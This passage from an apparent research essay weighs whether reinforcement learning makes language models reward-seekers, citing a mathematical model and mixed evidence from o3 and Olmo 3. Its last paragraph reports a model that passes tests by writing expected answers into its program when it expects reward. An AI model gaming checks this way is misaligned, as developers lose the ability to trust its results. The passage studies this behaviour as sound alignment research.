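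The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can win from a very low starting frequency if training is diverse enough, and the diversity required grows in a regular way as the starting frequency falls. A comment on the post identifies the most important assumption, which is that what the trained model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If it doesn't, the general strategy has to spread separately in each environment, and in the example above it would lose its advantage.

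Evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that it grew during training in OpenAI's o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Neither study varied the diversity of training, so neither tests the prediction directly. A proper test would be to train copies of one model on the same amount of data from, say, one, ten and a hundred environments.

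Correctly forecasting that a model will seek reward would not be enough to predict its behaviour, because that depends, as with o3's promises, on what the model believes about its grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could pass some tests by writing the expected answers into its program, and does so only if it expects this to get more reward.
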